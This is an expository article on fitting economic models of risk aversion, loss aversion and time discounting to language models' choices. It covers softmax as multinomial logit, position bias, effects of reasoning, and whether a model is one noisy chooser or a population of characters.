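# Structural estimation of utility curvature and discount rates from language-model choices

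## Utility, discounting and noisy choice

Economists use structural estimation to measure preferences from choices. The researcher writes down a formula for how a chooser values the available options, with one or more unknown numbers, then searches for the values that best reproduce the actual choices. One such number, utility curvature, describes how the chooser treats risk. Another, the discount rate, describes how much less a payment counts because it comes later. Economists have long estimated both for people. More recently, researchers have asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same questions about lotteries and payments at different dates, and have fitted the same formulas to the answers. How these programs handle risk and delay has practical consequences because they now give financial advice and sometimes spend users' money.

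### Utility over money

A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50: the average of its prizes, each weighted by its probability. Many people would still rather have $40 for certain. Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, accommodates this by letting the value of money grow more slowly than the amount. Each sum x has a utility u(x), and the chooser ranks lotteries by their average utility, not by their average number of dollars. The most common formula for u is

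u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), or u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

Economists call this family constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, and r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When r = 0, utility is linear, so every extra dollar adds the same utility and the chooser cares only about expected value. The chooser is risk-averse when r is positive and risk-seeking when r is negative.

Suppose r = 0.5, so that u(x) = 2√x. The utility of $100 is then 20, the utility of nothing is 0, and an even chance of each has an average utility of 10. A sure $25 also has a utility of 10, so $25 is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount exactly as good as the gamble. For a prize X with probability p, and nothing otherwise, the certainty equivalent is X·p^(1/(1−r)) when r is below 1. It falls quickly as r rises, from $42 at r = 0.2 to about $3 at r = 0.8 for the $100 lottery. At r = 1 or above,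 the utility of zero dollars is minus infinity, and a lottery with any chance of paying nothing becomes worthless however large its prize. A fitted r near 1 therefore means very different things in tasks with and without zero prizes.

To estimate a chooser's r, experimenters often use a price list, an ordered series of binary choices in which one option improves step by step. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) contains the best-known example. In each of its ten rows, the subject chooses between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries have the same chance of paying the higher prize, which starts at 10% in the first row and rises by ten percentage points per row to 100%. Someone with linear utility takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. The switching point gives a range for r. Four safe choices put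 it between −0.15 and 0.15, five between 0.15 and 0.41, and six between 0.41 and 0.68.

CRRA utility assumes that relative risk aversion is constant at all stakes. If every prize is multiplied by the same factor, the factor cancels out and choices should not change. Holt and Laury tested this by scaling up the prizes. When they paid in cash, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 at the original stakes to 6.0 at 20 times those stakes and 7.2 at 90 times. With hypothetical prizes, scale made little difference. The difference between cash and hypothetical prizes is relevant here because experimenters do not pay language models.

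### Gains, losses and distorted probabilities

Expected utility theory leaves stated probabilities alone and draws no line between winning and losing. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, changes both. Its outcomes are gains and losses measured from a reference point, usually the chooser's current position. The version in wide use comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, and its value function has two branches:

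v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^b for losses.

The exponents a and b control curvature, so that a does the work of 1 − r. Below 1, they make the chooser less and less sensitive to amounts further from the reference point. The multiplier λ is loss aversion, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and λ = 1 means equal weight. A second function replaces each stated probability p with a decision weight:

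w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, w leaves probabilities unchanged. When γ is below 1, it overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. If a lottery has several gains or several losses, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities and uses the differences as weights, so that a plainly worse option can't receive a higher value.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted these functions to the choices of 25 graduate students. For each lottery, a computer showed seven sure amounts, then seven others spaced more closely around the point where the student had switched between the lottery and the sure amount. They took the midpoint of the final bracket as the certainty equivalent. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses. The median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At γ = 0.61, a stated probability of 1% is weighted as roughly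 5.5%, 50% as 42% and 90% as 71%.

With an exponent of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the even chance of $100 is worth $45. Adding the probability weighting lowers its value to $37, close to the $36 that the median student gave it. Most of the caution in this answer therefore comes from the treatment of probability rather than the curve of the value function. An economist who fitted CRRA to the same answer, with no weighting function, would report an r of about 0.3, whereas the prospect-theory exponent corresponds to an r of 0.12. Both models describe this one choice equally well. Utility curvature and risk aversion are therefore different things, even though one determines the other under expected utility theory, and a value of r can't be interpreted without the rest of the model it came from.

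The 1992 medians also do not hold for all people. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral Econometrics for Psychologists*, estimated γ at 0.986 from the lottery choices of students in Florida, which is almost no distortion. Their estimate of λ depended on the reference point. When they defined gains and losses as the task worded them, λ was below 1, meaning that losses weighed less than gains. When they let the reference point vary, the best fit to the same choices put it at $4.50, and λ rose to 2.72.

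### Delay

The usual model for payments over time multiplies the utility of each payment by a weight that shrinks with delay, then adds up the results. In exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, the weight after t years is δ^t, where the discount factor δ is the weight on utility one year away. The annual discount rate ρ can be defined by δ = 1/(1+ρ), so a δ of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25%. *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) uses this definition, while *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) uses −ln δ, which gives a rate of 22% for the same δ.

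Psychologists mostly prefer hyperbolic discounting, which Cheung's *Time Preference* (2024) credits to Mazur (1987). In this model, a payment of x after a delay t is worth x/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Behavioural economists favour David Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic model, which gives an immediate payment a weight of 1 and a payment t years away a weight of βδ^t. The present-bias factor β applies once to every delayed payment, and setting β = 1 gives the exponential model.

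In the following values for a delayed $100, δ = 0.8, k = 0.25, β = 0.8, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $80.00 | $80.00 | $64.00 |
| 2 years | $64.00 | $66.67 | $51.20 |
| 10 years | $10.74 | $28.57 | $8.59 |

The exponential and hyperbolic columns are identical at one year, so choices between "now" and "in a year" fit both models equally well, however many are collected. Distinguishing the models requires varying the delay.

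The models differ in substance on whether choices stay consistent over time. Given a choice between $100 now and $120 in a year, the exponential chooser values the later sum at $96 and takes the $100. This chooser makes the same choice if both payments move five years into the future, because the ratio between their values has not changed. The hyperbolic chooser also values the later sum at $96 today, but with both payments five years further off, the values are $44 and $48, so this chooser prefers to wait. Five years on, when the $100 is available immediately, the hyperbolic chooser will reverse the plan and take it. Under the quasi-hyperbolic model, a reversal happens only when the earlier payment is immediate. With $100 against $130, for instance, the chooser takes $100 today, since the later sum is worth $83, but prefers to wait whenever both payments lie in the future. Cohen and colleagues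 show that, among discount functions that depend only on the length of the delay, the exponential is the only one that never produces such reversals.

Price lists can also measure discounting. The researcher holds one payment fixed and improves the other until the chooser switches. If utility is linear, someone indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year has a δ of 80/100, but a curved utility function can make the same answer consistent with much more patience. Cohen and colleagues also criticize the general practice of offering people dated payments, because utility is supposed to come from consumption and hardly anyone spends a payment on the day it arrives. A language model consumes nothing, so its δ can only describe how its answers respond to the amounts and delays in the question.

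### Inconsistent answers

The model so far is deterministic, so for a given r the chooser should always take the better lottery. People do not choose this consistently. In the first round of Holt and Laury's price list, 28 of 212 subjects went back to the safer option after switching away from it, which no value of r allows. This is a severe problem for estimation because a deterministic model gives the preferred option a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. A single answer that conflicts with a candidate r therefore gives the whole set of answers a probability of 0 under that r, and this may happen for every candidate. Drichoutis and Lusk point out in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* that the theories are deterministic but any attempt to estimate them needs an assumption about randomness.

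The usual remedy is a random utility model, in which the chooser picks the option with the highest sum of systematic utility and a random shock. One standard assumption about the shocks leads to the logistic choice rule:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(U_A − U_B))).

Here U_A and U_B are the utilities that the model assigns to the two options, and κ is choice precision. At κ = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. As κ grows, the rule approaches the deterministic model, and the option with the higher utility is chosen almost every time. Answers are mixed mainly when the two utilities are close, which is roughly how people choose. Some papers report the reciprocal, 1/κ, as a noise parameter.

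The researcher then estimates r and κ by maximum likelihood. For each trial pair of values, the researcher computes the utilities of both options in every question, converts their difference into a choice probability, and multiplies together the probabilities of the observed answers. This product is the likelihood. A computer adjusts r and κ to maximize its logarithm, which is easier to handle because it is a sum.

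Suppose a chooser decides ten times between a sure $30 and a 50% chance of $100, and ten times between a sure $20 and the same gamble. The chooser takes the sure $30 seven times and the sure $20 three times.

| r | κ | Predicted share taking $30 | Predicted share taking $20 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 47% | 45% | −13.80 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99% | 1% | −30.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 72% | 26% | −12.27 |
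| 0.504 | 0.85 | 70% | 30% | −12.22 |

The first row is the best fit with linear utility. Both sure amounts are far below $50, so linear utility can fit the frequent choice of $30 only if the answers are almost random. In the second row, the curvature is about right but the precision is far too high, which makes the six minority answers very improbable. The last row is the maximum and reproduces the shares exactly, as expected with two parameters and two questions. Ten thousand repetitions of the first question alone would not have identified r and κ, because many combinations of them yield 70%.

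The values of κ in the table are not comparable between rows with different r, because changing r changes the units of utility. With only twenty answers, the data also would not reject linear utility at the conventional 5% level, since twice the gap between the first and last log-likelihoods is 3.17, below the critical value of 3.84.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each score by the temperature, τ, raises e to the power of the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. It then samples the next token at random with those probabilities. If the only possible tokens are "A" and "B", with raw scores of 2 and 1, the answer is "A" 73% of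 the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5 and 62% at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the answer becomes "A" every time. With two tokens, the formula has the same form as the logistic choice rule. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the scores for "A" and "B" then depend on what that reasoning happened to contain.

A model can give different answers when a question is repeated, and researchers can analyse the frequencies of those answers much as they would a human subject's. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and fitted prospect theory with a logistic choice rule. They estimated the parameters by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed choice rates, a common alternative to maximising a likelihood.

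### What a fitted model adds to a count

The share of questions on which a language model takes the safe option is simpler to report than fitted parameters, but it depends as much on the questions as on the chooser. The chooser in the example above took the safe option 10 times out of 20, and it would look far more cautious with sure amounts of $45 and $40 in place of $30 and $20. The fitted parameters separate the chooser's preferences from the effect of the questions, so they can be used to predict answers to new ones. For a choice between a sure $60 and an 80% chance of $100, the estimates in the last row of the table imply that the chooser will take the lottery about 60% of the time. The estimates can also be compared across tasks. An r of 0.504 falls in the range that Holt and Laury assign to six safe choices, although their price list has different prizes and no sure amounts until its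 final row. If the same chooser made only two safe choices on that list, something would be wrong with the fitted model, which a count of safe choices alone would not reveal.

The predictions depend on the assumed formula. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) give an example in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, using CRRA utility and normally distributed noise. One chooser has r = 0.8 and fairly precise choices, and the other has r = 0.3 and noisier ones. Between a sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16, the model predicts that the first takes the sure amount 65% of the time and the second 62%, as their coefficients would suggest. When all the amounts are tripled, the predictions become 69% and 74%, so the chooser with the higher r now takes more risk. Sung and Wincelberg prove that under CRRA such reversals arise for some lotteries across a very broad class of assumptions about noise. Extrapolating from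 small stakes to large ones is therefore hazardous even when the fit at small stakes is excellent.

For this reason, researchers test a fitted model on choices that were not used to fit it. When Ge and colleagues did this, the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates for lotteries with stated probabilities was 1.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but only 0.55 for its older GPT-4.1. The parameters therefore summarise GPT-5.1's answers very well but GPT-4.1's rather poorly.

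Estimating these parameters doesn't depend on assuming that a language model wants money or anything else. A spreadsheet that computes 2√x for each prize and prints the option with the higher average would yield r = 0.5 with perfect precision, yet nobody would say it has desires. Economists are used to reading such estimates as descriptions of choices, even for people. Andersen and colleagues note that one may treat the equations as a description of mental steps, but that economics does not require it. Ge and colleagues similarly call their estimates a "compact behavioral summary" and not a definitive mechanism.

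## Treating token probabilities and repeated answers as choice data

The temperature formula and the logistic choice rule are the same model. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* and use it to estimate risk aversion in twelve language models. The equivalence is exact, but it applies to tokens such as "A" and "B", whereas a preference is about what those tokens stand for. Most of the difficulty in using a model's answers as choice data comes from this difference.

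### Sampling as a random utility model

Let s_i be the raw score of token i. Imagine that the software added a random shock to every score and printed the token with the highest total,

U_i = s_i + τε_i.

The shocks ε are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which a draw falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)). Token i is chosen if every other token j has a shock ε_j smaller than ε_i + (s_i − s_j)/τ.

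Hold ε_i at some value z. Since the shocks are independent, the probability that all the rivals fall short is a product of terms exp(−e^(−z)·e^((s_j − s_i)/τ)), one for each rival. To allow for every possible z, multiply this product by the Gumbel density, e^(−z)·exp(−e^(−z)), and integrate. Substituting t = e^(−z) leaves a simple integral:

∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j e^((s_j − s_i)/τ).

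The sum K = Σ_j e^((s_j − s_i)/τ) runs over the whole vocabulary, including i itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by e^(s_i/τ) gives e^(s_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/τ). This is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into token probabilities. Economists know it as the multinomial logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for choices among several options.

An economist studying people can't observe their utilities and has to assume a distribution for the random shocks that affect their choices. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, a researcher can directly record the scores the model assigns to possible tokens, and the only shocks come from the software's random number generator.

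None of this shows that a model has preferences, because the identity can't fail. Any two positive probabilities are the softmax of some pair of scores. A model that always scored "A" three points above "B", whatever the options, would satisfy the proof perfectly. For the scores to carry a preference, the gap between them has to follow the contents of the options:

s_A − s_B = κ(V_A − V_B).

Here we assume that the utility V depends only on an option's contents and that V and κ stay the same across prompts, though these assumptions can be false.

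### Portfolio choices by twelve models

Buchanan and Foster ran their experiment in June 2026 on seven open-weight and five proprietary models, all answering without prior reasoning. Each prompt described two annual portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, asked for the preferred one, and ended with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token would be a label. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The assumed utility was

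V = μ − b(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. The term in brackets is the average squared return, so V is the expected value of x − bx² for a return of x. At b = 0 only the expected return matters, and a positive b means risk aversion. They chose a utility in which b enters linearly because CRRA combined with additive noise can fail to identify risk aversion.

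Their sample prompt compares a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% deviation to one with a 12% return and a 20% deviation. The utilities are 5 − 125b and 12 − 544b, which are equal when b = 7/419, or about 0.0167. A chooser with a smaller b prefers the 12% portfolio.

For the open-weight models, estimation is a linear regression. If Δμ is the difference in expected return between the two portfolios and ΔR is the difference in average squared return, the score gap should equal κΔμ − κbΔR. The slope on Δμ therefore estimates κ, and minus the slope on ΔR divided by the slope on Δμ estimates b. For the proprietary models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often each answer came up in 20 repetitions and maximised a likelihood in which the log-odds of choosing "A" are (κΔμ − κbΔR)/τ. They call the likelihood grouped because it needs only the number of "A" answers for each menu (pair of options).

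In the table below, fit means R² for the first seven models and a pseudo-R², a likelihood-based analogue, for the last five. The two are not comparable. The last two columns give scores on consistency tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | b | κ | Fit | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.632 | 0.936 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.889 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
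| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 1.482 | 0.977 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.897 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.886 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.634 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.425 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
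| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.886 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Every model is risk-averse, but all still rank the 12% portfolio above the 5% one. κ affects how reliably a model chooses the portfolio it ranks higher. Ignoring any effect of the labels, the estimates imply that Gemma 4 chooses the 12% portfolio more than 99.9% of the time and Ministral only 55%.

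To compare b with the coefficient r from CRRA utility, suppose the portfolio holds all of the chooser's wealth. Relative risk aversion at a return of x is then 200b(1 + x/100)/(1 − 2bx), which is 200b at a return of zero, so the estimates correspond to values from about 0.6 to 2.3. This conversion is rough, partly because the chooser's other wealth isn't specified in the prompt. If the portfolio held only half of the chooser's total wealth, the figures would double. Quadratic utility also makes relative risk aversion rise with the return, and at Ministral's b of 0.0114, any return above 44% lowers utility. Portfolios with a standard deviation of 55% would exceed that return quite often.

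The high fit for the open-weight models is partly due to the choice of menus. An algorithm picked the pairs that would be most informative about b and κ, which tend to be extreme ones. When Buchanan and Foster drew pairs at random instead, R² fell to between 0.48 and 0.71. The estimates of b moved by 12% at most, but κ rose for every model, in one case by nearly half. This rise would be expected if scores respond less than proportionally to large utility differences, in which case a single κ can't describe both easy and difficult choices.

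Wording was a more serious problem. Llama 3.1 8B had a b of 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with neutral synonyms and 0.0002, which is almost risk neutral, when a compact table presented the same facts. Ministral's b fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either alternative, so it ranks as the most risk-averse model only with the standard prompt. Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 with all three wordings. The two Llama models, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all date from 2024. The seven newer models have estimates between about 0.003 and 0.005 if Ministral's is taken from either alternative wording.

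### Position bias and irrelevant options

Researchers can check some consequences of a stable utility without estimating anything. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models passed the tests concerning the options' economic content. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. Rankings rarely formed cycles, and the share of consistent triples was above 0.95 for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, where it was 0.857.

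The failures came from features that should not affect the choice. The reflexivity test offered the same portfolio under both labels. A chooser without position bias would pick each label half the time and score 1. A score near 0 means that nearly all the probability falls on one label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

Mirroring removes this bias from the estimates. The researcher presents each pair twice, swapping the portfolios between the labels. If the first label has an advantage α in the score, the two score gaps are α + κ(V_A − V_B) and α − κ(V_A − V_B), and half their difference is the part due to content. For Ministral, the average α was 0.38, while the estimated content gap in the sample prompt was only 0.22 in favor of the 12% portfolio. With the 5% portfolio listed first, as in that prompt, Ministral would choose it 54% of the time. With the order reversed, it would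 choose the 12% portfolio 65% of the time. Its preferred portfolio depends on the order, so recovering the content gap requires both versions.

The appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper shows that position bias affects choices between different portfolios, which contradicts the main text's claim that it affects only identical ones and so has no economic consequence. Position never decided the choice in the 1,260 mirrored pairs where one portfolio was plainly better. But the model picked the same position in both layouts 14% of the time when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good by the fitted formula. Trade-offs between risk and return are the choices that identify b.

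The advantage also varies between menus. For Qwen 3 8B, α was 0.30 on the algorithm's menus and −0.97 on random ones. Mirroring corrects for this variation because it adjusts each pair separately. The likelihood for the proprietary models instead has a single intercept for the label, so any variation around it acts as extra noise and lowers κ.

Averaging score gaps works better than the common shortcut of averaging the two layouts' probabilities. With a content gap of 1 and a label advantage of 4, the better option has a probability of 99.3% when listed first and 4.7% when listed second, for an average of 52%. A researcher who fitted that average would infer a content gap of 0.08 instead of 1, and would describe a model with a strong position bias as nearly indifferent.

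Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a position bias in a two-player game that the pooled choice shares hid. When the payoffs were symmetric, Gemma 4, reasoning before each answer, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies in one role. Each action's pooled share was still exactly one half because the design balanced the order. Letters affected choices too, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, without reasoning, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Foster therefore varied letters and order separately, while Buchanan and Foster's mirroring always lists "A" first and removes the two effects together.

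The last column of the table measures the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. A multinomial logit with fixed utilities has this property. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio, worse than both originals, and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's average of 0.920 corresponds to a change of 17%.

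These scores depend on κ as well as coherence, however, so they can't be used to rank the models by coherence. Both indices compare probabilities, so the same inconsistency in utility lowers the scores more when κ is high, and a model that answered at random would score 1 on both. Llama 3.1 8B has the best independence score and by far the lowest κ, while Gemma 4 has the worst score and the highest κ. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is an exception, with a high κ and an independence score of 0.802. Buchanan and Foster attribute the link between the two kinds of failure to a shared sensitivity to position, but differences in κ could produce much of it.

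### Scores, log-probabilities and samples

For an open-weight model, a single run over the prompt (a forward pass) gives every score without sampling error. The researcher still has to check that the model was about to answer the question. If the researcher discards all tokens except the two labels and rescales the labels' probabilities to sum to one, the result looks like a choice even when the labels originally had almost no probability. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

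In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many readers out of 100 would answer it correctly. Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question instead. In one case the five permitted forecasts had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, yet rescaling them to sum to 1 still produced a tidy distribution. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way predicted readers' success no better than chance. Starting the model's reply for it with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised ranking accuracy from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

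Buchanan and Foster likewise began the open-weight models' replies with "I choose Option". This also guards against mistaking the article "A" for a choice of option A in a reply such as "A possible answer could be C", a problem described in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025).

Companies that keep their models' parameters private sometimes return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, obtained the top five for GPT-5.2 and the top 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had to exclude Claude, which returns none. The two answer labels together held at least 98% of the probability on average in every model they used, so truncation had little effect. It would matter more in a lopsided choice, where the less likely label can drop off the list,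 leaving only an upper limit on its probability. The returned probabilities can approximate how often each answer would appear if the same query were repeated, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes.

Without token probabilities, the researcher has to repeat the question. Suppose the score gap is 1 at a temperature of 1, so that "A" has a probability of 73%. Estimating that share from 20 answers gives a standard error of 10 percentage points, and two standard errors either way covers score gaps from about 0.1 to 2.6. For larger gaps, the answers are nearly always unanimous, and 20 identical answers can't distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 8. Repetition is therefore most informative on menus where the model is close to indifferent, but position bias also distorts choices most on those menus.

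At a temperature of zero, repeating a question adds almost nothing because the model always answers with the higher-scoring label. Answers to many different menus can still bracket b, since each shows which side of indifference the model is on, but they don't show how large the score gaps are. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) fitted a multinomial logit to temperature-zero answers to estimate what models would pay for features of a hotel room. With sampling switched off, the "noise" in such a fit comes from choices that the utility formula fails to predict. If the formula predicted every choice, the estimate of κ would be infinite. The researchers also tried several smaller models and dropped them, partly because they kept picking the first room whatever it offered.

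Temperature (τ) also makes κ harder to identify. Sampled answers depend on κ and τ only through the ratio κ/τ, so a model with κ = 1 at a temperature of 1 and one with κ = 0.5 at a temperature of 0.5 give identical answer frequencies on every menu. Collecting more answers or adding menus doesn't separate κ from τ. If the researcher sets τ, multiplying the estimated ratio by τ recovers κ. If the provider fixes τ without disclosing it, an apparent difference in κ between two companies' models may only reflect different temperature settings. The risk parameter b is unaffected because it is a ratio of two slopes, so τ cancels. Deliberately varying the temperature adds no information, because it rescales every log-odds by a known factor.

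### Immediate and reasoned answers

All the estimates in the table come from answers given without reasoning first. When a model does reason first, the softmax identity still holds for each token, including the final label, but only given the text before it. The overall probability of answering "A" is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model's reasoning favours "A" 70% of the time. Because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model reaches the label, the label's probability in any single reply will be close to 0 or 1, and estimating the 70% takes repeated replies. A logistic curve may still fit the frequencies of the answers, but the softmax no longer guarantees that shape, so the researcher has to assume it, as with human subjects.

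Buchanan and Foster provide the most direct comparison for risk aversion. They prompted four of the smaller open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | b, immediate | b, reasoned | κ, immediate | κ, reasoned | α, immediate | α, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
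| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

With reasoning, estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two, by between a quarter and nearly a half, so no simple correction converts estimates made without reasoning into estimates made with it. Choices also became more precise, but position bias grew faster than precision. Dividing the position bias α by the precision κ expresses the bias in points of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth 4.5 points to an option without reasoning and 14 points with it.

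These are small models instructed to explain themselves, and newer models trained to reason provide better evidence. Foster compared immediate and reasoned answers from the same model weights in a game where one action offered a much larger top prize. When the top prize was $400, four times the base amount, Gemma 4's immediate answers chose the high-prize action every time it was listed first and never when it was listed second. After reasoning, it chose that action in nearly all its replies, though order still decided the answer when the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action. A researcher who looked only at first tokens would have concluded that the larger prize had no effect on Gemma 4's choices.

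Reasoning also made choices more orderly in other comparisons. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and paired every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick an outcome less often after it improves. With reasoning on, the share of outcomes with no such reversal across the seven versions rose from 25% to 58% in GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54% to 74% in GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 41% to 59% in the full GPT-5.4. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, without reasoning, the probability of choosing an option often barely changed with its expected-value advantage, which would appear as a κ close to zero in a fitted model. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the order of the lotteries and whether the wording described gains or losses affected the choices of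 the conversational models but not those of the reasoning models.

In Buchanan and Foster's four models, reasoning changed b as well as κ. Less noise alone would have raised κ and left b unchanged, so more orderly choices do not necessarily express the same preferences. First-token estimates therefore describe how a model answers when it has to answer at once. They are useful to someone who deploys the model that way, but they are weak evidence about an agent that deliberates before it spends money.

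### One noisy chooser or a population

When a model picks the safe option in 70 replies out of 100, fitting κ means treating the other 30 as noise around one set of preferences. Economists often fit people's choices with a mixed logit, which lets the utility parameters differ between individuals. Reusens and colleagues use the simpler multinomial logit because all their answers come from one model with one configuration, so they regard the variation as "sampling noise" rather than a difference in taste. This argument seems hard to reconcile with their data, which they collected at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most sampling noise.

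The alternative view starts from the fact that millions of people with different attitudes to risk wrote the training text. It treats a language model as a superposition of many possible characters, and each reply as a sample of one of them. Ajayi and colleagues trace this view to work by Murray Shanahan and others. If it is right, the 70% would be a share of characters, and the average b might not describe any of them.

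Answers to separate questions can't always distinguish the two accounts. In the earlier example, one noisy chooser with r = 0.504 took a sure $30 over an even chance of $100 in 70% of trials and a sure $20 in 30%. A population in which 30% accept both sums, 40% accept only the $30 and 30% always gamble would produce the same shares. Pairing the answers would distinguish the accounts, because the noisy chooser would take the $20 and refuse the $30 in 9% of pairs, while nobody in the population would. But researchers usually ask each question in a fresh conversation, so they can't tell which answers belong together. Asking both questions in the same conversation would solve this, but the model might then merely stay consistent with what it has already written.

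With three or more options, separate answers become informative. If everyone in a population ranks x above y and y above z, everyone must rank x above z, and weaker versions of this constraint apply when the shares are below 100%. Wasson and colleagues applied such constraints to first-token probabilities from five models that had to choose the worse of two moral violations. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking that the model followed at least half the time on every pair, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

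The 47 sets that failed the mixture test are also inconsistent with a multinomial logit with stable utilities, even though they seem to favor a single noisy chooser. Fixed utilities plus independent shocks produce a random ranking on every draw, so this logit is itself a mixture of rankings. Position bias may explain some of the failures, since each set used one listing order, and reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. The questions were also about morality rather than money. Still, Buchanan and Foster's transitivity test checks only which option in each pair has the higher probability, so their models could pass it and fail the stricter mixture test.

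Pooling can hide the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all its sets, four of the five models passed both tests, and their rankings looked much alike. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

Answer frequencies also may not match the frequencies of opinions in the training text. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) argue in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that language models tend to reproduce average patterns from that text instead of its diversity. Foster found that models can't follow even explicit proportions. When told to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, Gemma 4 picked the likelier letter in all 23,040 immediate answers when the odds were unequal. A model that always picks the letter it was told to choose two-thirds of the time could plausibly also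 always give the opinion found in two-thirds of its training data, although the experiment did not test that.

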